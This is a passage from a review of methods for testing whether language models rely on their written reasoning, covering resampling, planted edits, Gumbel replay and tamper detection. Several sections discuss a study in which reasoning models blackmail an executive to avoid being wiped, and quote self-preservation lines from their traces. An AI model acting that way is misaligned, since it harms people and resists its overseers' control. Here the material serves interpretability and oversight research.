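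Sentences that differ in meaning usually differ in other ways too. Bogdan and colleagues found that the model tended to replace a calculation with another calculation and a doubt with another doubt, but often replaced a plan with a different kind of sentence. The score for a plan therefore partly compares planning with not planning, while the score for a calculation mostly compares one calculation with another. The replacement may also be longer or more confident, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the change in content.

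The filter works worst where the model has little choice about what to write. If only five of 100 replacements differ in meaning, the score is based on five answers, and one unusual run can change it a lot. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such runs. These runs may also be unrepresentative, for example because the model had already gone off course when it wrote something unexpected.

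### Ideas that come back

A sentence removed from one place can return further on. If the model skips "17 × 4 = 68" now but works it out three lines later, its answer will be the same, and the step will look unimportant. Macar and colleagues measured this tendency as resilience. For a target sentence, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Delete the sentence and have the model continue from that point.
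2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (again the median), add one to the score, go to that sentence, and resample from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the target sentence is "I must avoid being shut down". The resampled text includes "I need to stop the wipe" five sentences later, so the resilience score becomes 1 and the model resamples from just before that sentence. The second continuation contains "my priority is to survive", which raises the score to 2. The third never repeats the idea, so the final score is 2. An idea near the start of a trace has more text after it in which to reappear than one near the end, so researchers should compare sentences at similar positions.

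A stricter version of counterfactual importance then uses only runs from which the idea has disappeared completely:

Counterfactual++ importance = D[p(A′ᵢ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

The condition now covers every sentence from position i onwards, not only the replacement itself.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used this measure to study why models blackmail. In their fictional scenario, a company's AI assistant learns from emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Models that threaten to expose him often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

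The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, planning or expressing self-preservation.

Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, so it couldn't show which ones drove the blackmail. On the stricter measure, self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences about planning the blackmail scored higher. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling.

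A divergence of 0.002 corresponds to moving the blackmail rate from 50% to about 53%. Chance alone would usually produce a larger divergence, since two sets of 100 runs from the same model, with two reasonably common outcomes, differ by about 0.01 on average. The low figures therefore suggest either that the outcome hardly varied at these points, which would leave a self-preservation sentence little opportunity to change it, or that the averages pooled many runs.

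The sorting rules make the finding somewhat stronger because they required the language model to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasised survival, which should have raised that category's scores. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, and the blackmail rate barely changed.

They nevertheless describe this as a null finding, not as proof that the models had no drive to survive. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt after the sentence was removed, so a model could respond to the threat without stating that motive. The experiment shows that writing "My primary goal is survival" had little effect on what these models did next.

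### A built-in advantage for plans

The high scores for planning are less reliable, because the stricter measure selects runs by what the model writes after the deletion. Suppose half of all runs end in blackmail whether or not a planning sentence is deleted, and that after a deletion, the runs that end in blackmail are exactly those that first restate the plan. Keeping only the runs that don't restate the plan then removes every case of blackmail. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69, even though deleting the sentence had no effect on the blackmail rate.

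The resilience procedure is less drastic because it resamples from the point where the idea returns, redirecting the run instead of discarding it. But a model that can't write anything resembling a plan to blackmail will have difficulty blackmailing anyone, while a model that can't write that it wants to survive can still do so easily. Some of the gap between the two kinds of sentence therefore results from the measure itself.

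A researcher could check how much the measure reflects text the model has to write to carry out the blackmail by applying the same filter to a sentence that only announces the action, such as "I will now write the threatening email". If that sentence also scores highly, the measure reflects such text as well as the reasoning that leads the model to choose blackmail.

### Steps the model would always take

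Resampling can only compare reasoning that the model writes itself, so it can't show how a model that multiplies well would respond to an error like "17 × 4 = 78". A researcher has to plant the error to test that.

The same limit affects correct steps. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in its trace. Each part of the calculation may be necessary, since a different result would lead to a wrong answer. But as with Mahale's agent when it always takes the same action, redrawing any part changes nothing, so every step has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps changed the odds.

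On harder problems, the measure can distinguish steps that look alike. In one geometry trace, the model twice suspected a mistake. Questioning the problem setup did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer, but questioning the coordinates of one point raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a sign error. Such large changes were rare. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step and counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps in their main test set met this threshold.

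Testing each of the hundreds of steps in a trace separately would produce many false alarms. Du and colleagues instead assumed that the model's chance of reaching its answer stays level for a while and then jumps, and searched for the jumps. Their method uses runs from neighbouring steps to reduce noise, but it could miss a gradual rise like the one Macar and colleagues saw with hinted traces.

A hint in the prompt can remove the variation that resampling needs. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B, this time in thinking mode, to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt hinted at a particular verdict, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, and only 15% of traces had a consequential step. The hint had apparently settled most verdicts before the reasoning began, but the model could still have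 been basing its verdict on the trace. If every possible trace leads to the same verdict, resampling can't show whether the model used the trace.

### Forking at a single token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had already resampled at a finer scale. They went token by token through one GPT-3.5 response to each question. At each position they tried up to ten tokens to which the model assigned a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations after each. They looked for forking tokens, where a different choice leads to a very different set of answers.

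In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. At that token, the model began to write "Mia Sara", another actress, and nearly all later continuations gave that wrong answer. Other forks were much less obvious. In a word problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by", although the bracket only introduced a detail that the solution didn't need.

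The table shows how often a statistical test found at least one abrupt change, using 30 questions per task. The last column estimates the chance that the model completes a response without choosing a token that would shift the answers drastically.

| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Chance of no drastic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 13% |
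| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32% | 26% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27% | 18% |
| Story endings | 7% | 27% |
| Coin flips | 0% | 20% |

The chance in the last column should be given by the standard formula, the product of (1 − h) over all positions, where h is the probability of picking a token that causes a drastic shift. Bigelow and colleagues print a different formula, 1 minus the product of the h values, which would stay near 1 for almost any long text. The falling curves they report fit the standard formula.

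Their method may also exaggerate the forks. They weighted each sampled continuation by the probability that the model gave it, but a model already produces likely continuations more often, so the weighting counts that probability twice. In long texts, one or two of the 30 continuations could dominate the result and make two similar sets of answers look very different.

Even if forks are rarer than these figures suggest, they make a sentence's importance harder to interpret. If an opening bracket can change the answer, a sentence may score highly because of incidental wording. Researchers can test this by sampling several sentences with the same meaning and checking whether they have similar effects.

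### Replaying the same random choices

Ordinary resampling can't show how a particular run would have gone if one sentence had been different, because each continuation also uses new random numbers. Mahale's solution, reusing the original random numbers, also works for language models.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used a sampling rule called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token t, the program draws a random number gₜ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

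next token = argmaxₜ [log p(t) + gₜ]

This leaves every token's probability unchanged but separates it from the randomness in sampling, which the program can store and replay after an edit.

Suppose the model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the log of the token's probability gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, so the model writes "So", which has the higher total. If an earlier edit raises the probability of "So" to 0.7, the totals become −0.16 and −0.70, and the model still writes "So". If the edit lowers it to 0.5, the totals become −0.49 and −0.19, and the model writes "Wait". With this rule, a token can change only if some alternative has become more likely relative to it. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), which introduced the rule as a causal model,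 calls this property counterfactual stability.

In one test, Llama-3-8B had written a sad story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. When the model sampled with new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original numbers, it stayed the same for longer but still ended differently, with the captain wishing for her lost love and getting him back.

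Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* how to draw random numbers that would have produced a given text, which is useful when the original numbers were not recorded. They used this method to study a version of GPT-2 edited to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model placed it in Paris and regenerated them with the edited model, using random numbers drawn this way. Rome appeared as the location in 54.6% of the new versions, and unrelated parts of the sentences often changed too.

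Replaying a reasoning trace could show whether an edit changes individual answers even when the average stays the same. Suppose 50% of runs give the correct answer both with and without a certain step. The step may do nothing, or it may correct the answer in some runs and make it wrong in as many others. Ordinary resampling gives an average effect of zero in both cases, but replaying can tell them apart. Replaying doesn't change the expected average effect, because a replayed run is still an ordinary sample from the model given the edited text.

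The result for an individual run depends on the sampling rule, though. A program could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 and go down the list of tokens until their combined probability exceeds it. Both rules give every token the same probability, but they could produce different text when a run is replayed after an edit. The researcher has to choose a rule because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, experiments on the model's outputs can't determine which one gives the right counterfactual.

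Long traces are also difficult to replay because each stored random number is tied to a token position. If an edit makes a sentence one token longer, all the later tokens are sampled with the wrong numbers, and the replay from then on is little different from a fresh sample. The experiments so far have used chat replies, stories, encyclopaedia sentences and invented census records. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing, with a setting for how strongly the old random numbers influence the new text. None of these experiments tested whether a replayed reasoning trace stays close enough to the original to be useful.

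### The cost of many continuations

Resampling takes a lot of compute because every sentence needs its own set of continuations. A trace of 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, like those in *Thought Anchors*, needs 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, that comes to about 30 million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each of their much shorter responses. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

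One way to reduce computation is to use many traces and resample each only lightly, instead of resampling a few intensively. For the interview decisions, Macar and colleagues collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, grouped similar sentences, and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" for each group. On one résumé, remarks that the candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 percentage points. On another, a reminder that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised it by 7.5 points. Smaller effects are harder to trust. For example, the sentence "The candidate is John Smith" seemed to lower the rate by 2.6 points on one résumé and raise it by 1.5 on another.

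*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which deletes one sentence at a time from the question or the trace and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. The method generates no new text, and each pass through the model covers all the later sentences at once. A 144-sentence trace with a three-sentence question therefore needs only 148 passes, one for each deletion and one for the original.

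AttriCoT makes this saving by measuring effects within one given trace. Wei and colleagues distinguish these from effects on the range of traces that a model might write, which resampling measures. If deleting "17 × 4 = 68" makes the existing line "total 408" much less likely, AttriCoT will score the deleted step as important. Under resampling, the model might write the step again or multiply another way, and still answer 408. AttriCoT also reintroduces the problem that resampling was meant to avoid, because the model must process a trace with a gap that it might never have left itself.

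## How much the measured effect changes with the substitute

Results from truncation, planted errors and resampling are hard to compare across papers because the models, questions and metrics usually differ too. A few experiments avoid this problem by using several substitutes on the same models and questions.

### The same kind of sentence from four sources

In their insertion experiment, Macar and colleagues kept a sentence's intended meaning fixed and varied its source. They used six meanings that might discourage a model from blackmail: an alternative option, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, and a question about the current approach. The researchers wrote some of the sentences and took others from another model's traces, the same model's traces in other contexts, or resampling at the point of insertion.

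They inserted the sentences at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance, and repeated the test in a second scenario, about whistleblowing. In both scenarios, only the resampled sentences changed the outcome much. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. They repeated this on competition maths problems. The table leaves out the acknowledgements, which make up the remainder in each setting.

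| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Whistleblowing, no effect | Whistleblowing, plan changed | Maths, no effect | Maths, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
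| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as other substitutes, but it changed its plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. Most of the difference came from the model acknowledging resampled sentences more often, 21.1% of the time compared with about 10% for the others. The rate of plan changes therefore can't explain why resampled sentences reduced blackmail so much more.

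The direction of the changes may explain it. In one example, the model's reasoning about the passcode needed for the wipe was followed by a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach. The model then turned to the executive's affair, which counts as a change of plan but brings the model closer to blackmail.

On maths problems, the order is partly reversed, with the model ignoring resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. But they also rated the size of each insertion's local effect from 0 to 5. Resampled sentences had the highest average, 3.84, and handwritten ones the lowest, 3.49, so which source had the most effect depends on how the same insertions are scored.

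The resampled sentences may also come from different places in the traces. A researcher can insert a handwritten doubt anywhere, but can select a resampled one only where the model sometimes expresses doubt, and where it may already be likely to revise its reasoning. In the maths experiment, the standard error for resampled sentences was three times as large as for the other sources. If the ratings were equally spread out, there would have been about one ninth as many resampled cases.

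When an agent with access to token probabilities chose the sentences to insert, they still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence more probable was not enough to give it the same effect. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on blackmail whether or not they were resampled, so resampling doesn't make every sentence influential.

Later work on steering models by editing their traces found the opposite, that inserted text changed behaviour more than resampling did. But Macar and colleagues selected samples that expressed a wanted meaning, whereas the steering work only rejected samples that contained unwanted phrases. A model can avoid a phrase and still express the same intention in other words, much as deleted ideas often return later in a trace. Both results are therefore compatible with the view that text sampled in place has a strong effect when its content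 is new.

### Four edits in eight languages

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied four edits to traces in eight languages. They expected models to rely more on written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. Models are trained on far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they should rely on the trace more often for factual questions in Yoruba. Language should matter less for maths questions, because the model has to do the calculation in either language.

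The study used 1,347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its professional translations. Four of the eight subjects, such as clinical knowledge and world religions, depend mainly on knowledge, and the other four are in mathematics and formal logic. To estimate how much text was available in each language, the study counted tokens in a large web corpus, which has about 2.8 trillion in English and 43,000 in Yoruba. The four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

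The edits were:

- keeping only the first third of the trace
- replacing every character with a dot
- replacing one word with its antonym
- paraphrasing the first three quarters and letting the model write the rest.

After each edit, Resck and colleagues remeasured the probability of the original answer. They calculated the drops in probability and log-probability, and checked whether a different answer had become the most likely.

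The expected contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of edit and score. It was statistically significant in seven, including all three scores for dots and for antonyms. The trends within each kind of question were much less consistent. The table shows how measured reliance changes with each tenfold increase in available text. A negative number means models relied more on their traces in languages with less text. Changed answers are in percentage points, and bold marks statistically significant trends.

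| Edit | Knowledge, log-probability | Reasoning, log-probability | Knowledge, changed answers | Reasoning, changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | −0.08 | **0.24** | 1.3 | **1.4** |
| Dots | **−0.15** | 0.08 | −0.2 | **2.3** |
| One antonym | **−0.16** | 0.01 | **−1.4** | −0.2 |
| Paraphrase | **−0.22** | −0.03 | **−1.2** | **−1.5** |

The results with antonyms fit the hypothesis best. On knowledge questions, reliance rises as text becomes scarcer, but on reasoning questions it hardly changes. Individual answers follow the same pattern. Among knowledge questions that a model answered in both English and Yoruba, the antonym changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

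Truncation gives different results. On knowledge questions, its trend is not significant, and its direction depends on the score used. On reasoning questions, truncation suggests that models rely more on their traces in languages with more text, while paraphrasing, scored by changed answers, suggests the reverse for the same models and questions. Both of these trends are significant. Trace length doesn't explain the truncation result. One possible explanation is that traces in Yoruba, where only 31% of the models' valid answers were correct, contain less useful reasoning for truncation to remove.

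The paraphrasing result can also be interpreted in two ways. The paraphrases differed substantially from the originals and changed 16% of answers, twice as many as the antonyms did. Resck and colleagues therefore treat paraphrasing as corruption and take a changed answer as a sign that the model relied on the trace. Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to look for a hidden code. Under that interpretation, the same changed answers would make traces in languages with little text look less faithful.

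The choice of score mattered more for paraphrases and antonyms than for truncation and dots. The two probability scores ranked traces almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Their correlation with changed answers was about 0.8 for truncation and dots, but only 0.64 for paraphrases and 0.48 for antonyms, because most drops in probability left the answer the same.

Two opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. On reasoning questions, the antonym affected more answers in languages with less text, but by a smaller amount each time, so the average in the table stayed flat. On knowledge questions, it affected the answer's probability in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, but the typical drop in those cases did not differ significantly between the two languages.

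### When one edit becomes a different edit

The antonym edit differed somewhat between languages. The editing model changed a single word, as instructed, in 67% of English traces but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of its edits, mostly in those two languages, rewrote or cut much of the trace. When Resck and colleagues controlled for how closely the edited trace matched the original, the trend on knowledge questions halved, from −0.16 to −0.08. The contrast with reasoning questions shrank less, from −0.17 to −0.13.

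A larger problem is that the models often failed to produce a usable trace and answer. The share of valid responses fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba, and for one model, Aya-Expanse-8B, it was only 4% in Yoruba. Leaving out Aya and Llama, the two models with the fewest valid responses in these languages, changed the contrast between knowledge and reasoning as follows, using log-probability:

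| Edit | All four models | Gemma and Qwen only |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Dots | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| One antonym | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Paraphrase | −0.19 | 0.03 |

The contrast changes sign for truncation and paraphrasing. Dots gave the most stable result, with a significant contrast in 19 of 21 checks across the three scores. Dots don't require a second model to write the edit, so the substitute is made the same way in every language. Even so, the trend depends heavily on Swahili and Yoruba, because the other six languages have much more text.

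### One model with scores from −0.04 to 0.65

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one question set, LogiQA. For their own measure, they ran the model with and without a trace and identified internal features that were active at the answer in both runs. They then removed those features from the run without a trace and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

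For comparison, they applied the four familiar edits and a method that makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in one step of its reasoning.

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dots | 0.648 |
| Early answering | 0.647 |
| Planted mistake | 0.395 |
| Unlearning | 0.222 |
| Removing shared features | 0.145 |
| Paraphrase | −0.045 |

The scores for the four edits and for removing shared features measure how much the probability of the answer drops. The unlearning score is the share of steps for which unlearning changed the answer, so its size can't be compared with the others. Across the four edits, the estimated effect ranges from a 65 percentage point drop in the answer's probability to a 4 point rise.

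The effects of dots and early answering differ by less than 0.001, as we'd expect if the partial trace helped the model no more than a row of dots did. Planted mistakes lowered the probability less, perhaps because the model regenerated the later steps and could repair the error. The paraphrase score is unsurprising if the paraphrases kept the meaning, so it doesn't suggest that the model ignored its trace.

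Wang and colleagues evaluated faithfulness on questions where the model chose the same answer with and without reasoning. If the comparison also used only such questions, reasoning did not change the model's choice on any of them, yet cutting the reasoning short still lowered the answer's probability by about 0.65. A score based only on changed answers might have been far lower.

The measures also rank individual traces differently. The new measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 with the four edits and 0.25 with unlearning. Wang and colleagues expected low correlations because the measures test different things, and they present the comparison as a small check that their measure isn't redundant. The comparison can't show which measure is best because it covers only one model and one dataset.

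### Traces that pass one test and fail another

If the edits all measured the same property, training a model to score better under one should improve its scores under the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several traces for each question and scored them with one edit. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

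Scores under a different edit improved in 45 of 72 combinations of model, training method and edits on OpenBookQA, and in 51 of 72 on LogiQA. That is two thirds overall, and we'd expect half if the edits had nothing in common. The combinations share models and training runs, so they are not 144 independent tests. Still, the edits appear to overlap somewhat without being interchangeable.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers the same set of measures, reports that training for early answering raised the early-answering score by only 0.003, with a confidence interval that included zero. If training for one measure fails to improve the score on another, the training may therefore have had little effect at all.

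The best edit also depended on the questions. Sun and colleagues measured how much training on each edit improved the unlearning score, as a percentage of the improvement from training on that score directly. Filler reached 83% on OpenBookQA and 79% on LogiQA. Early answering was the second-best edit on OpenBookQA but the worst on LogiQA, at 23%.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares edits with human judgements. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers tested how well each edit identified the unfaithful ones. They used the F1 score, which is out of 100 and is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful traces and raises few false alarms. The table shows four of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

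| Questions and model | Planted mistake | Step removed | Early answering | Paraphrase | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7 | 46.2 | 53.3 | 42.9 | 37.4 |
| Algebra, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Biology, GPT-4o-mini | 15.4 | 13.2 | 35.7 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Biology, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 51.7 | 20.3 |

Among these four edits, planted mistakes scored highest in seven of the 16 combinations, removing steps in four, paraphrasing in three and early answering in two. Planted mistakes did best on algebra for three of the four models. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because each step in a calculation depends closely on the others, so an error is more likely to affect something important.

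The labels are an imperfect standard because the experts looked for signs in the text of the traces, such as skipped steps and selective explanations, and couldn't observe what the models had used. A model may rely fully on a trace that skips a step, so an edit could correctly detect the reliance and still give a result that doesn't match the label. But this can't explain why the results differ so much between edits, since all of them were compared with the same labels.

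### Which rankings survive a change of substitute

Large differences between tasks are the most likely to remain when the substitute changes. Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, for example, kept nearly the same order under truncation and planted mistakes. Resck and colleagues found a contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions that also kept the same direction under almost every edit and score, although it weakened or reversed when they left out two of the models. The trends behind that contrast were less stable, and on reasoning questions their direction depended on the edit.

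Rankings of models change more easily. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B recovered about equally well from an early false fact in a maths trace, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did much worse after an early paraphrase. A test that used only the false fact would have missed this difference. Resck and colleagues found the contrast between knowledge and reasoning in all four of their models when they used log-probability, but not in Qwen when they counted changed answers.

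Rankings of individual traces seem to be the least reliable, because Wang and colleagues report weak correlations and the detection scores in *FaithCoT-Bench* are inconsistent. Averaging over hundreds of questions can show that a model needs its reasoning more for algebra than for school science, even if different edits give conflicting results for many of the individual traces. A single edit is therefore much better evidence about a task than about the faithfulness of a particular trace.

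## Whether models notice that their reasoning was changed

A test that edits a model's reasoning trace measures how much the model relies on its reasoning only if the model treats the new text as its own. The usual justification for assuming this is that a model can't distinguish its own reasoning from an edited trace. *Unreliable narrators*, an introduction to the subject from the Canadian research institute Amii, gives this justification.

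But the text itself can reveal an edit. If a model multiplies well, "17 × 4 = 78" in its trace is good evidence that something is wrong. If the model then ignores the trace, the measured effect partly reflects distrust of strange text, as it did for the invented model described earlier.

A model might report an edit when asked, mention it without being asked, or behave differently without saying anything. Researchers calculate faithfulness scores from the model's answers, so noticing an edit affects the score only if it changes the model's answer. Most of the research, however, is about what models report.

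### What a model could notice

How easily anyone could spot a substitute depends on how much it differs from the model's own text. Suppose half of a set of traces are untouched and the other half are substitutes drawn from Q. If P is the distribution of the model's own traces, no reader of the text can judge which are which with an accuracy above:

Best accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σᵣ |P(r) − Q(r)|

For example, suppose half the traces are substitutes, and they differ from the model's own traces only in that they all use a method found in 30% of the model's own. The best strategy is to call every trace with that method a substitute. This catches all the substitutes but also flags 30% of the untouched traces, so the accuracy is 85%. If the substitutes are instead fresh samples from the model, they have the same distribution as the untouched traces, and the limit is 50%. The model's activations can't raise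 this limit, because the model computes them from the same text.

In practice, a model may still use its activations to recognise unlikely text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. Adding the word's activation pattern at positions before the reply made the models more likely to say they had meant it, and they sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

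The models had therefore used activations from before the word, which reflect what they were about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. A random word in a one-word reply is also much easier to notice than one altered step in a trace of several hundred lines.

### Asking models about edited traces

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The questions came from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AIME. Across their experiments, they used six edits:

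- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole of the text given to the model
- substituting another model's trace for the same question.

To test detection, they edited half of the traces and left the rest alone. They placed each trace in the model's reasoning block and warned the model that someone might have modified it. In one setup, the model saw a complete trace and only had to say whether it had been modified. In the other, it saw the first half of a trace, finished the reasoning, answered the question, and then said whether the trace had been modified.

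The models were usually only a little better than chance (50%) at telling whether their reasoning had been changed, and the difference was often not significant. Even when the second half of the trace was missing, most results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were not significantly above chance. An untouched trace rarely stops in the middle of an argument, so a careful reader should have done much better. Accuracy tended to be higher on AIME, but the margin of error there is about ±18 percentage points because there were only 30 problems, with one attempt at each.

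Without a warning, the models detected changes to their reasoning no better than chance. They didn't comment on anything odd, even when half the trace was missing or another model had written all of it.

Models were also no better at spotting edits to their own traces than to other models' traces. On MMLU-Pro, the difference was not significant for any of the four models. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to spot odd reasoning, not on knowledge of their own style. However, the prompt told the models when a trace came from another model, so this comparison doesn't test whether they would have recognised the source themselves.

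In a further test, the researchers told the models what kind of edit a trace contained and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the rate of locating an inserted step ranged from 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen), but the models located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. Those low figures aren't comparable with the 50% for yes-or-no verdicts, because a random guess at one step in a long trace would nearly always be wrong.

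The inserted step was easy to find because it was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest and the global climate. When a language model instead wrote a step that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the text before it, yes-or-no detection fell below chance, with models flagging untouched traces more often than edited ones. Models are therefore much more likely to recognise an unrelated Wikipedia passage as an edit than a small error in a calculation.

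In some of the successful detections, the model had only noticed an error. Qwen flagged one substituted trace because the trace concluded that a theory was not renormalizable, then ended with the option that said it was. Qwen could have made the same mistake itself, so noticing it doesn't show that Qwen recognised the reasoning as someone else's.

Zhu, Bassman and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had six frontier models look for edited passages in stories the models had written. The models did better than chance, but by a smaller margin in longer stories, and edits near the beginning and end were the hardest to locate. If the same is true of reasoning, edits to long traces should be especially hard to find.

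Napa and colleagues extended *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, an informal study from November 2025. In that study, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues edited the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on 500 competition maths problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, but they were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Models may therefore notice inserted reasons for or against blackmail more easily than a changed line of algebra.

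### Arguments against a model's own preference

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found clearer signs that models notice. The researchers asked eight models to choose between everyday options, such as indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then prefilled an argument for the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main experiment, the tested model had written these arguments itself on request.

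After the model continued writing, the researchers asked it whether all the earlier text was its own and had it answer without reasoning. Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the planted arguments, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. They also recorded whether the model abandoned the position the planted text argued for, which they call resistance.

| Place of the planted text | Flagged when asked | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
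|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Beginning of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5's reports thus often did not match its behavior. When the planted text began the answer, the model usually followed the argument, even if it later disowned it. When the planted text was an earlier reply, the model more often changed its choice without flagging anything.

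A model that resists the edit may not have noticed it, because a model that answers the question from scratch will also return to its usual choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart without access to the models' internals.

When another model reworded the arguments in its own style, the odds that a Claude model would flag them rose by a factor of 4.7 to 22.7, but resistance barely changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the Claude model's preference. If the same holds for reasoning traces, another model's style would mostly affect what Claude models report, and a conclusion that opposes their preferences would affect their answers.

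The gap between resisting planted reasoning and recognising it widened on questions about ethics and about the model's own goals, such as whether it would say that gaining power is its highest priority. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the planted arguments on these questions, compared with 48.7% on everyday preferences. But its accuracy at telling planted text from its own fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it either criticised the question or treated the planted text as its own mistake, for example by saying it had been overthinking. In tests of misbehaviour, a model may therefore reject most of the planted reasoning without recognising that it came from elsewhere.

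### Why the two studies differ

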